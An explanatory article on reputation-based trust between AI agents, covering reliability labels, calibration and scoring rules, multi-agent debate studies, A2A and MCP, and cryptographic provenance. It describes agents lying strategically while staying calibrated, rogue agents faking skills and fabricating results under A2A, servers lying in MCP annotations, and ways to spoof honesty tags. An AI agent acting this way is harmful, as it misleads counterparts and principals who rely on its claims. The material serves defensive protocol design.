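# Reputation-based trust between AI systems: stated reliability, credibility records and sanctions

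## How one AI system can vouch for what it tells another

In reputation-based trust between AI systems, one system decides how far to believe another by looking at how the other's earlier claims turned out. The idea comes from online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes how these ratings add up to a score that helps a stranger decide whether to deal with the rated party. The score also gives the rated party a reason to behave well, since future customers will see it.

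AI agents are programs, mostly built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by calling software tools, sending messages and sometimes spending money. The *sender* is the agent that makes a claim, and the *receiver* is the agent that decides whether to rely on it. Each acts for a different *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests it serves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most present-day agents have no hidden agenda against their own users. They expect this to change once agents trade on behalf of many people and firms, because an agent will then face counterparts whose objectives it does not know.

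### One claim, followed to its end

Agent A does market research, and agent B buys parts for a manufacturer. A tells B that a certain supplier has 400 units of a part in stock, names the supplier's inventory page as its source, and gives the claim a reliability of 0.9. B places an order, learns a few days later whether the units were in stock, and updates its credibility record for A.

A first attaches a label of 0.9 to its claim, which states the probability that the claim is true. The label only means something if the claim can turn out false, as "the supplier had 400 units on Tuesday morning" can. "The supplier is well stocked" is too vague, because A could argue afterwards about whether it was true.

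Proof of origin covers both the message and the information in it. A digital signature can establish that the message came from A and that nobody changed it on the way. B also needs the source of A's number. If A names a page that B can open, B can check the claim with a lookup. If A cites a private conversation with the supplier, B has to rely on A's account of it.

Then B decides whether to rely on the claim. Suppose the order earns B's principal $200 if the stock exists and costs $800 if it does not, because an assembly line stands idle. If B puts the probability of the claim at p, the expected gain is 200p − 800(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. More generally, with a gain g and a loss l, B should rely on the claim when p > l/(g + l). B should estimate p itself and treat A's stated 0.9 only as evidence. If 0.9 is accurate, the order gains $100 on average. But if B's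 record shows that A's claims at 0.9 have come true three times in four, B should use 0.75. The order then loses $50 on average, so B should look elsewhere or pay for a check.

Jøsang calls the estimate p *reliability trust* and distinguishes it from *decision trust*, the willingness to depend on something in a given situation, which changes with the stakes even when p does not. His example is a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person who refuses to climb down it in a fire drill will sensibly use it in a real fire. If a backup supplier cut B's possible loss from $800 to $200, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and A's word would again be enough. Following Falcone and Castelfranchi, Jøsang notes that the formula fails when a loss is so large that a party will not accept the risk at any probability or payoff.

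The fourth step is the verdict, in which B finds the claim true or false depending on whether the parts arrive. Tomašev and colleagues make this step central to their framework for delegation between agents because payment release, reputation updates and liability assignment all happen only after it. They would also change the record retroactively if an error surfaced long after the matter was considered closed. However, if B declines to buy, it may never learn whether A was right.

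In the last step, B raises or lowers its estimate of A, and A gains or loses future business. Tomašev and colleagues add a more graded penalty, under which an agent with a poor record may still get work, but with a cap on transaction value and mandatory oversight. Harsher penalties include forfeiting a deposit. B needs to judge A over many claims before imposing any penalty, since one false claim labelled 0.9 is weak evidence against A. Even a perfectly calibrated sender will be wrong about one time in ten when it uses that label.

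### Four properties that "trustworthy" runs together

When B calls A's message trustworthy, B could mean any of four things, each of which can be false while the other three are true. The message is *authentic* if it came from A and nobody altered it. It is *honest* if A believes it. A is *competent* if its beliefs tend to be true, and *calibrated* if its stated reliabilities match results, so that claims it rates at 0.9 are true nine times in ten.

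Authenticity fails if A finds 40 units and reports 40, but someone who controls a server between the two agents changes the figure to 400. B then orders parts that do not exist, even though A was honest, correct and properly confident. Worse, B will lower its rating of A for a claim A never made.

Signatures solve that problem, but they don't stop a supplier with valid credentials from lying. Jøsang objects that conventional computer security protects the owner of information from intruders, whereas users of online services often need protection from the people supplying the information. He borrows the terms "hard security" for authentication and access control, and "soft security" for the social controls, such as reputation, that deal with deceitful suppliers. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) similarly distinguishes cyber-security,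 which addresses whether an agent is compromised, from computational trust, which addresses whether an uncompromised agent is competent and worth relying on.

A good calibration score does not by itself show that a sender is honest. Suppose A always knows the true stock level and sends B 100 signed claims labelled 0.9. It tells the truth in 90 and lies in the ten where a false report benefits its principal most. B's tally shows perfect calibration, because 90% of the claims are true. A good score does limit how often the sender can lie, and the limit is lower for claims labelled 0.99 than for claims labelled 0.9.

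Only A's competence fails when it works from week-old catalogues, believes what it reads, is right six times in ten and labels its claims 0.6. This is the least harmful of the four failures because B can see from the label that the claims are unreliable. An honest mistake without such a warning is more dangerous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee whose paranoia leads him to believe in a bribe, so that he honestly makes the wrong call.

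Poor calibration can cost B money even when the sender is sincere. The sender described earlier is right three times in four but sincerely puts 0.9 on every claim. B's threshold for placing an order lies between 0.75 and 0.9, so B places orders that would be profitable if the 0.9 were accurate but lose money on average. If A is instead right 19 times in 20 but labels its claims 0.7, B passes up orders it should have placed.

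Researchers who test language models measure honesty separately from competence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, treats the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to deceive as its belief, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The test measures honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts, so a model can score well on honesty and badly on accuracy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, but notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

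B usually cannot tell from a single false claim whether A lied or erred, because A belongs to another firm and B can neither inspect its internals nor test it with a battery of neutral questions. The distinction matters more for setting a penalty than for deciding whether to rely on a claim. In the formula, p is the chance that the claim is true, whatever the reason it might be false, whereas a fine may deter a liar but cannot give an honest sender better data.

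There is also a dispute about whether "says what it believes" is a sufficient definition of honesty. A system held to that rule could comply by coming to believe convenient falsehoods. For example, A could sincerely believe that an item is in stock whenever selling it would profit A's principal. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) attributes this "strategic delusion", along with negligent falsehood, to an overly simple definition, and proposes a more demanding one. The narrow definition is enough here because self-deceived and lying senders both make false claims, and a record of verdicts catches one as readily as the other.

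### Trust and reputation

*Trust* is one receiver's expectation about a sender, while *reputation* is what a community believes about that sender. Jøsang illustrates the difference with "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." In the second case, the speaker has private knowledge, usually from direct dealings, that outweighs the reputation. For example, B might have bought through A thirty times without trouble while other buyers complain about A. B would be right to give its own experience more weight, but perhaps not to ignore the complaints, since thirty orders is a modest sample and the complaints may concern something B has not yet asked for.

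Trust also depends on the subject, since A may be very reliable about stock levels but unreliable about delivery dates, and a single score hides this. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that depends on context, so an agent with a high overall reputation can still fall short of what one receiver demands for a high-stakes task. Their "threshold" is closer to Jøsang's decision trust than to his reliability trust. Authors often switch between the two, so it helps to check which one they mean.

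A method's name doesn't show whether it computes trust or reputation either. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), an experiment in repeated negotiation between language-model agents, adapts the beta reputation system so that each agent keeps its evidence about each counterpart private. By the definitions above, this version computes trust. When B alone keeps a record, A loses one customer by lying, but A can lose many if B's verdicts reach a shared record. B must then also worry about whether the other contributors to that record are honest.

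### Where agents exchange messages today

Two open protocols carry much of this traffic. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation two months later, links agents across companies. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists supply chain, finance, insurance and IT operations among A2A's uses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, links an agent to tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits.

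The running example would use both A2A and MCP. B first fetches A's *agent card*, a structured file that lists A's skills, its address and the login method it requires. B authenticates, sends its request as a task, and receives the result when A reports the task complete. Meanwhile, A uses MCP to query the supplier's inventory database. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that shopping and merchant agents already communicate over A2A for product discovery, pricing and order fulfilment, with a companion protocol to authorise payment.

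Neither protocol settles whether B should believe A. A2A's designers chose what they call opaque execution, in which agents work together without exposing their reasoning, memory or tools. This protects trade secrets but prevents B from seeing how A arrived at 400. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned the A2A specification into a formal model of 37 states and found eleven attacks that break none of the protocol's rules. In one, a rogue agent advertises skills it does not have, receives confidential data along with the task, and returns a fabricated result without triggering a protocol error. The attack works because the agent itself asserts every field in the skills section, and the specification has no mechanism for anyone else to attest to those claims. Version 1.0 added optional signing for agent cards, but Lotfi and colleagues had already assumed that everyone used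 it. A signature identifies a card's publisher but does not verify the card's contents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the cards as "fundamentally self-claims" and asks who vouches for their accuracy.

MCP has the same problem with tools. A server can mark a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, and a client might then skip asking its user for confirmation. In a post on these annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers write, "An untrusted server can lie." The specification therefore treats each annotation as a hint, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server, and each client decides how much weight to give it. The maintainers suggest asking whether a proposed annotation needs trust to be useful. A read-only mark does, unlike a display name, because the decision it informs only makes sense if the client believes the mark.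 A's 0.9 also needs trust, so it gives B almost nothing to act on if A is a complete stranger.

This gap is partly a division of labour between standards. When Google donated A2A, it listed agent identity, security and reputation among the topics for further standards to complement the protocol. *InterSAGE* (2026), one proposal for a complementary layer, notes that existing protocols define what agents say to each other, and treats why they should trust each other as a separate question. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes describing each capability more fully in optional fields beside the skills on an A2A card or the definition of an MCP tool, so that agents that ignore the fields could still connect. Attestations and reputation records would go into a separate append-only log, filed under each agent's identity, where any caller could look up an agent's history.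 The paper gives equilibrium results and an illustrative simulation, but no measurements from a live system.

Any such layer needs a lasting memory of how partners performed before, but Dignum and Dignum (2025) observe in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that most agentic systems treat every interaction as stateless and keep no such memory. They compare ten concepts from older multi-agent research with current practice, and mark trust and reputation "Absent". Both researchers come from that older tradition, but theirs is a position paper and they did not count deployed systems, so "most" is an informed judgement. Protocol design has since moved further towards statelessness. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped protocol-level sessions, and each request now travels on its own so that any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Applications may still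 keep whatever state they like.

B's developers would therefore have to build the record themselves. For each claim, it would need to include the sender's identity, the exact wording, the named source, the stated reliability and the eventual verdict. If the log stored only "right" or "wrong", it would omit the stated reliability of 0.9, and B could not check whether A's claims at that level turn out to be true nine times in ten.

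## What a stated reliability means and how accurate it is

When A labels its stock claim 0.9, it gives B an estimate of the chance that the supplier has 400 units. A could also attach a commitment about its own conduct, such as "I am not deceiving you here." A keeps this commitment as long as it believes what it tells B, even if the shelf turns out to be empty. The commitment therefore gives B no value of p to compare with its threshold of 0.8. But if B believes the commitment, it can rule out deception as a reason the claim might be false.

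### A label that promises honesty

AI companies routinely lie to their own models in tests, for example by inventing scenarios to see how a model reacts. They also control nearly everything a model sees. A model therefore has good reason to doubt even a company's sincere offers, such as payment in return for evidence about the model's goals. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes making such offers believable with an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that the company would show a model only when the company was being honest.

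Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea into a sample company policy that puts honesty tags before and after a statement. The company would commit not to lie or otherwise intentionally deceive in anything between the tags. It would use them rarely, and a model should not treat their absence as a sign of deception. The draft allows two exceptions. Pretraining data may contain the tags next to false statements, so that the model can learn from real discussions of the policy. Testers may also put falsehoods between the tags if a model has to withstand any input and the company cannot filter the tags out, but they must first train that model not to expect the truth there.

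The company could break the commitment by lying between the tags. Forethought's safeguards against this are administrative. Only designated staff may use the tags, the company logs every use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter.

Outsiders could also fake the label by typing its tags into a prompt. The company would strip the tags from user input, but it can only do that where it controls how people reach the model. A near copy with odd spacing or different capitals might get past the filter. A user might also persuade the model that some other string is the real tag. Forethought suggests training the model to tell lookalikes from the real tags and filtering out similar strings as well.

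A model can do little to check the tags itself. Redwood Research considers a cryptographic version, in which the model would trust only someone who proved they had a secret key, but knows of no scheme that a language model could verify in its own forward pass (the computation that produces the next piece of text). The model would need an external tool, and Forethought points out that the company could fake the tool's answer.

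A and B would be better placed, because B's ordinary software can verify a signature. But the signature would only prove that A made the promise. To show that A broke it, B would need evidence of what A believed at the time, and B has no access to that.

B can test an estimate using only outcomes, but it needs many of them. Suppose A gives 20 claims a reliability of 0.9 and 15 turn out true. A sender whose 0.9 was accurate would do that badly or worse about 4% of the time, so B should be suspicious but not certain. If 75 out of 100 were true, chance would not be a reasonable explanation. Neither result would show whether A had misjudged its accuracy or deliberately misstated it.

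### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring calibration, the match between labels and results, requires many claims at each label. Few claims share exactly the same label, so researchers usually sort them into bins and measure the gap between the average label in each bin and the share of its claims that are true. The average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin, is the expected calibration error. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses it, among other measures, to judge the confidence of pairs of language models.

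A sender's reliability labels can have zero calibration error and still be useless. Suppose 70% of a sender's claims are true and it labels every claim 0.7. The labels are perfectly calibrated, but all of them fall below B's threshold of 0.8, so B never places an order. B could also have calculated the 70% from its own records.

A second sender is also right 70% of the time, but it can tell its strong claims from its weak ones. It labels half of them 0.95 and half 0.45, and both labels are accurate. B orders when the label is 0.95 and earns an average of $150 each time. This sender has *discrimination*, meaning its true claims carry higher labels on average than its false ones. The simplest measure is the average label on true claims minus the average label on false claims. This is 0.79 − 0.49 = 0.30 here, and zero for the sender that always writes 0.7.

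Suppose a third sender sorts its claims just as well but is overconfident, writing 0.99 and 0.90 where 0.95 and 0.45 would be accurate. If B trusts these labels, it orders every time and loses heavily.

| Sender (70% of claims true) | Labels, half the claims each | Share true at each label | Calibration error | Discrimination | B's average result over 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label throughout | 0.70 and 0.70 | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | $0 |
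| Sorts its claims | 0.95 and 0.45 | 95% and 45% | 0 | 0.30 | +$7,500 |
| Sorts, but overconfident | 0.99 and 0.90 | 95% and 45% | 0.25 | 0.05 | −$10,000 |

B can use its records to correct the overconfident sender's labels, reading 0.90 as 0.45, and earn the full $7,500. Correcting the labels of the sender that always writes 0.7 doesn't help, because that sender gives good and bad claims the same label. A receiver with a long enough record can therefore correct poor calibration, but it has to rely on the sender for discrimination, which means telling good claims from bad.

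The simple gap depends partly on how widely a sender spreads its labels. In the table, the overconfident sender sorts claims exactly as well as the sender above it but scores only 0.05, because its labels fall in a narrow range. Many researchers therefore use AUROC, which depends only on how the labels rank the claims. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher label than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Both senders that sort claims score 0.80, and the sender that gives every claim the same label scores 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

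### The Brier score

Calibration and discrimination describe a sender over many claims. To grade a single claim, B can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A true claim stated at 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. A false claim scores 0.81 if stated at 0.9 but only 0.36 if stated at 0.6, so a sender that states a lower probability gets a better score when it is wrong.

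The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a sender gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. Suppose A believes the claim is true with probability q and reports r. With probability q the claim is true and A pays (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − q it is false and A pays r². The expected cost is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

A's report affects only the term (r − q)², which is smallest when r = q. If A believes 0.75 and reports 0.75, its expected penalty is 0.1875. Overstating its belief as 0.9 or understating it as 0.6 raises the expected penalty to 0.21.

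Squaring the distance between report and outcome matters because the plain distance would reward false certainty. If B penalised senders by the plain distance, a sender that gave a claim a 0.75 probability of being true would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 0.75 and only 0.25 for reporting 1. Any sender that thought a claim more likely true than not would therefore do best to report 1.

Another common proper rule is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the sender gave to what happened. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the label on a false claim from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the log score, from 2.3 to 4.6, but moves the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98. A false claim labeled exactly 1 has an infinite log score, so anyone who uses this rule has to keep labels away from 0 and 1.

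The average Brier score over many claims reflects both calibration and discrimination. The sender that always writes 0.7 averages 0.21, the accurate sorter 0.15 and the overconfident sorter 0.25. The remaining term in the formula, q(1 − q), depends on how uncertain the claims were to begin with, so a sender can improve its average by making only easy claims. B should therefore compare two senders on similar claims if it can.

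A proper scoring rule guarantees only that honesty gives the best expected *score*. If A's principal earns a commission when B orders, A may accept a slightly worse score to make the sale.

### How well language models assess themselves for other models

Most of the evidence on this comes from multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. All the agents in these experiments aim to answer correctly, so the results show how well models estimate their own accuracy, not how often they deliberately misstate it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a survey, counts a debate as an exchange of uncertainty only if the messages or the update rule explicitly include it. Both A's 0.9 and the confidence figures in the experiments below meet that condition.

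Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran three-round debates among ten copies of the same small model, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B in turn. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult science, logic and accounting questions. Each agent gave an answer, a short rationale and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the second and third rounds, it also saw the other nine agents' answers, rationales and confidences, with the most confident agent first. In a control condition, the agents revised their answers the same number of times without seeing any other agent's response.

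Every model was badly overconfident in every condition. The worst case was Ministral debating the arithmetic problems. Its agents averaged 98.1 out of 100 in confidence and were right 14.4% of the time. If each agent had reported 0.981, their average Brier score would have been about 0.82, whereas answering 0.5 to everything would have scored 0.25. Even the best-calibrated combination, Qwen revising alone on the science and logic questions, averaged 93.5 in confidence with 62.2% accuracy.

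Receivers could not have corrected these figures by rescaling them, because confidence also discriminated very poorly between correct and incorrect answers. Before the agents exchanged anything, 78.5% to 95.6% of each model's confidence reports were exactly 100. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. A receiver that learns how often such a model is right when it reports 100 learns little more than the model's average accuracy.

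Debate made the agents' confidence worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. On the arithmetic problems, Ministral's correct agents were 5.9 points more confident than its wrong ones when they revised alone, but only 1.9 points more confident after debate. Qwen's gap on the science and logic questions shrank from 4.2 points to 1.4. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity: agents move to the majority answer and report high confidence whether or not it is right. Agents switched to the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, which fits this explanation. Ministral's arithmetic results fit it less well, since those agents followed the majority only 26.5% of the time. Their confidence also hardly rose, from 97.9 to 98.1, while their accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.4%.

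In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters adopted the majority answer 95.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the 7-billion version. Scale alone therefore did not reduce conformity in this one model family, but small models from earlier generations may still be a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

#### Correcting the labels before sending them

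If a model's raw confidence is inaccurate, a developer can try to correct it before other agents see it. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 on four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The two models answered independently, then took turns responding for two more rounds. If they still disagreed, the final answer was the one with the higher confidence.

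Lin and Hooi obtained a model's confidence both by asking it for a number and by computing one from the probabilities it had assigned to the words of its answer. They compared these raw scores with corrected ones. Their most dependable correction was Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a separate set of answered questions and uses it to turn each raw score into a probability.

Correcting the confidence figures helped most clearly when GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 debated questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using confidence computed from word probabilities. Accuracy was 80.5% without confidence figures and 80.1% with raw ones, so the raw figures did not help. With figures corrected by Platt scaling, it was 83.5%. Lin and Hooi also measured how often the correct model was the more confident when the two disagreed. In the opening round, this was 61% with raw figures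 and 67% with corrected ones. After one round of debate, it was 27% with raw figures and 57% with corrected ones, so a receiver given the raw figures would have done better to believe the less confident model.

Calibration can improve a ranking across models because each model gets its own correction, although rescaling one sender's labels leaves their order unchanged. If one model writes 95 when it is right 70% of the time and the other writes 85 when it is right 80% of the time, ranking them by the raw figures puts the less accurate model first, and separate corrections fix the order. Lin and Hooi therefore suggest that confidence has to be on a comparable scale across models before it is useful in a debate. B faces the same problem whenever two suppliers of information disagree.

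The benefit varied widely. When the models stated their confidence as a number, Platt scaling raised the same MMLU result only from 82.9% to 83.4%. On competition mathematics with Llama, it lowered accuracy slightly for both kinds of confidence. Another correction, histogram binning, replaces each score with the share of correct answers among those with similar scores. It sometimes lowered accuracy noticeably, in one mathematics test from 70.8% to 67.5%.

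Elahi and colleagues later built their own version of this method and tested it on pairs drawn from fourteen open models. It scored about 4 points higher than the better single model on university-level MMLU questions, but between 3 and 8 points lower on reading comprehension, stance detection and hate-speech detection. Debate without confidence figures gave almost the same results. Their models were smaller and debated for only one round, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, attaching corrected confidence to messages may not make a group of models more accurate on every kind of task.

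#### Training models to state confidence and use it

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. The reward used the log score, so a model's expected reward was highest when it reported its real chance of being right. A second reward, for correct answers, taught the models to take account of the confidence stated in other agents' messages.

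The reasoning behind this starts from a simple model of debate, in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and whenever it sees another agent give an answer, it adds one to that answer's count. Suppose three of an agent's five counts are for the correct answer, so its belief in that answer is 0.6, and the other agents are also right with probability 0.6. After one more message, its belief is 4/6 with probability 0.6 and 3/6 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.6, so on average the debate doesn't change the agent's belief in the correct answer.

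Confidence changes this if it carries information. If correct answers tend to come with high confidence and count double, the expected belief becomes 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 0.63, and it keeps rising over further rounds. Zhu and colleagues prove the general version, which requires higher-confidence answers to be correct more often on average. This is a condition on discrimination, and the untrained models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment barely met it.

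When five copies of a model debated over five rounds, training made them more accurate than ordinary debate did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 91.0% and Llama's from 85.0% to 88.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in the training, Qwen's rose from 33.9% to 35.0% and Llama's from 31.6% to 35.2%.

A simple majority vote among the five copies, without any debate, already gave Qwen 90.8% on GSM8K. Some of these gains also come from training the models to pick the best answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this by removing the confidence reward. With a more varied set of opening answers in both cases, adding confidence raised Qwen from 89.3% to 93.2% on GSM8K but only from 35.3% to 36.1% on GPQA, and it made almost no difference to Llama on either. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to exchange useful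 statements of confidence, but the confidence contributes only modestly to accuracy. Unlike A and B, the models also shared a reward for being right.

### Confidence along a chain of agents

B may receive A's claim through other agents. Suppose the claim is correctly labelled 0.9 and each agent that relays it has a 5% chance of garbling it into something false. After one relay, the claim that arrives is true with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. After two it is 0.81, and after three 0.77, which is below B's threshold. More generally, if a claim is true with probability p before a relay, the relay is faithful with probability f, and a garbled claim has a chance x of being true anyway, the probability after the relay is pf + x(1 − f). An agent that only forwards a message gives B no reason to be more confident in it than A was.

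An agent that relays a claim may unintentionally raise its stated reliability. If agent C is 99% sure that A reported 400 units, it may pass on "400 units, 0.99", which confuses the chance that A made the claim with the chance that the claim is true. C may also drop the label and forward the claim as a plain fact. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a fault in the interface between agents and argues that another confidence score would not fix it, because the original uncertainty has to be passed on with the claim.

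A single number omits the reasons for doubt. *LProp* (2026) observes that a score does not convey the alternatives a later agent would need to revise its view. If A passes on only 0.9, B knows there is a one-in-ten chance of error. If A adds that the inventory page may be a day old and that the warehouse held 40 units the day before, B can look for a newer page or order 40 units now. The extra detail makes messages longer and adds processing work, which grows with every step.

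*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* proposes attaching a representation taken from the sending model's internal state instead of a score or a verbal explanation. That might work inside one company's system, but it is harder to see how it would work between A and B, because their protocol hides each agent's internals from the other. B would also have no obvious way to check that the attached state was genuine.

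*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calculates confidence over the whole exchange. It scores each message by the probability the model assigned to its own words. When an agent revises its answer after reading other agents' answers, its new confidence is a weighted average of its earlier confidence and the confidence of the revised answer. The revised answer gets more weight if the agent had been less confident than those it read. The system's overall confidence is the average across all agents and rounds.

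On five benchmarks with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, this method separated right from wrong final answers better than methods that looked only at the last message. It beat the best of them by an average of 10.5 AUROC points. About two-thirds of the gain came from averaging over the whole exchange, and the rest from the weighting. Li and colleagues call the weighting a heuristic and "not a truth detector". It treats a confident agent as credible, so a confidently wrong agent would still gain influence.

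Confidence should rise along a chain when an agent adds evidence of its own. If C opens the inventory page and also sees 400 units, B has two reports that agree. Elahi and colleagues combine such reports by adding their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability c is log(c/(1 − c)). For two agreeing reports this gives

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)),

so two reports at 0.8 combine to 0.94. The formula assumes that the two agents' errors are independent. Here they are not, because a page that is out of date would mislead both A and C.

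Their correction multiplies the combined log-odds by a discount w, fitted on questions with known answers. A value of 1 treats the reports as fully independent. When two reports are equally confident, a value of 0.5 means that the second adds nothing, so two reports at 0.8 still combine to 0.8. Across 120 combinations of model pairs, confidence measures and methods, the best discount was below 1 in 118, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two reports at 0.8 combine to 0.86. For their main method, the discount cut the calibration error roughly in half, from 0.100 to 0.055 with confidence computed from word probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It left the ranking of answers almost unchanged.

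The discount of 0.65 is an average for models that had debated each other, so B should not apply it to every pair of reports. If C and another agent, D, both tell B that the supplier has 400 units, but both are repeating A's message, B has heard one report twice and should stay at 0.8. If C read the page and D phoned the warehouse, 0.94 may be about right. B might not be able to tell these two cases apart unless each message comes with a record of where its information came from.

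## Proving where a message came from

Each claim could carry its provenance, a record of where it came from, what supports it and who passed it on. B would then be able to tell whether C and D checked the stock separately or both copied A. However, C could invent that record as easily as the stock figure, so B needs provenance that C cannot write for itself.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, the file's *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a small change, such as 400 to 40, gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. If B keeps the hash of A's report, it can detect any later change by hashing the report again and comparing the two hashes.

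To sign messages, A generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. A's software computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if a single character of the message has changed. B must also know that the public key is A's, which registries that bind an agent to a name are meant to confirm.

A signature shows who sent the claim, not whether the claim is true. It still helps B keep a credibility record, because A cannot plausibly deny a claim it signed, and B can show the signed claim to others.

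An append-only log is a list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly edit. Many such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into one hash, called the *root*. With four entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in two pairs. Hashing those two results together gives the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs a *checkpoint*, which contains the root and the number of entries.

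To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends B that entry, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. B recomputes the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint. This *inclusion proof* needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different customers. Outside witnesses can expose this by signing a checkpoint only if it is consistent with all the earlier ones they have seen.

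A log entry can be false from the start. If A writes its own log, an inclusion proof shows only that A recorded the claim and has not changed it since.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh (2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol in which a separate service writes the log. Agents hold no keys, because a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie".

Before using any tool, A sends a request to the separate service, which Ghosh calls the attesting signer. The signer allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person, and logs the decision. For important calls, another program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. A can also run a tool itself and report the result, but the signer then marks the log entry as A's own report. A claim that rests only on such entries never counts as proven.

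When A writes to B, it attaches the log entries that support each claim, along with their inclusion proofs. The log stores the details of each tool call in scrambled form, and A reveals only the details that a claim needs. The signer then signs the whole message, adding the time and a one-time number so that B can recognise a repeat.

B can check all this without contacting anyone, using public keys it already trusts. It checks the signature, confirms that the message is addressed to it and is new, and recomputes the root for each entry. It also confirms that the entries come from A's own session, since A could otherwise borrow another agent's successes. B then compares the entries with the claim and grades it in one of three ways:

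- *Proven* means that an entry written by someone other than A establishes exactly what the claim states.
- *Unproven* means that the evidence is missing, comes only from A, or shows less than the claim.
- *Failed* means that the claim is malformed, its evidence does not check out, or the entries do not back it.

B must reject a message with a failed claim, but it can treat an unproven claim as A's unsupported statement. An honest sender that cannot supply proof is therefore not treated as a liar. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the verifier marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

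#### Checking the delegation chain

The sender of a request also needs authority to make it. Suppose a manager at B's company lets B order up to 400 units for the next hour, and B hands part of the job to a purchasing agent with a limit of 200. PCM records this as a chain of *grants*, each stating who may make which request, within what limits and until when. The chain must start with a person's logged approval of the exact terms, and the first grant lasts at most 24 hours. Later grants can tighten the limits but cannot loosen them or last longer.

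When the supplier's agent receives the order, it checks every link again. It would refuse a grant that raised the purchasing agent's limit to 500, even if a faulty signer had signed it. Ghosh tested eleven grants that a correct signer should have refused, and the verifiers rejected all of them. Every grant in the chain must carry the same signer's key as the message, so B could not pass its authority to an agent at another firm that uses a different signer.

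#### What PCM could prove about the 400 units

PCM's first version covers only four kinds of claim, none of them about stock levels: that a test command ran successfully, that a named person approved something, that an agent reached a certain internet host, and that an agent wrote a file with certain contents.

At most, A could prove that it reached the supplier's website. If A fetched the inventory page through the executor, B could confirm when A made the request and, if A revealed the call's details, which page it asked for. But the log records only whether the call succeeded, not what the page contained, so A could have seen 40, reported 400 and attached a valid proof of the visit. Saving the page to a file would not help, because A chooses what to write and the proof would show only that A wrote "400".

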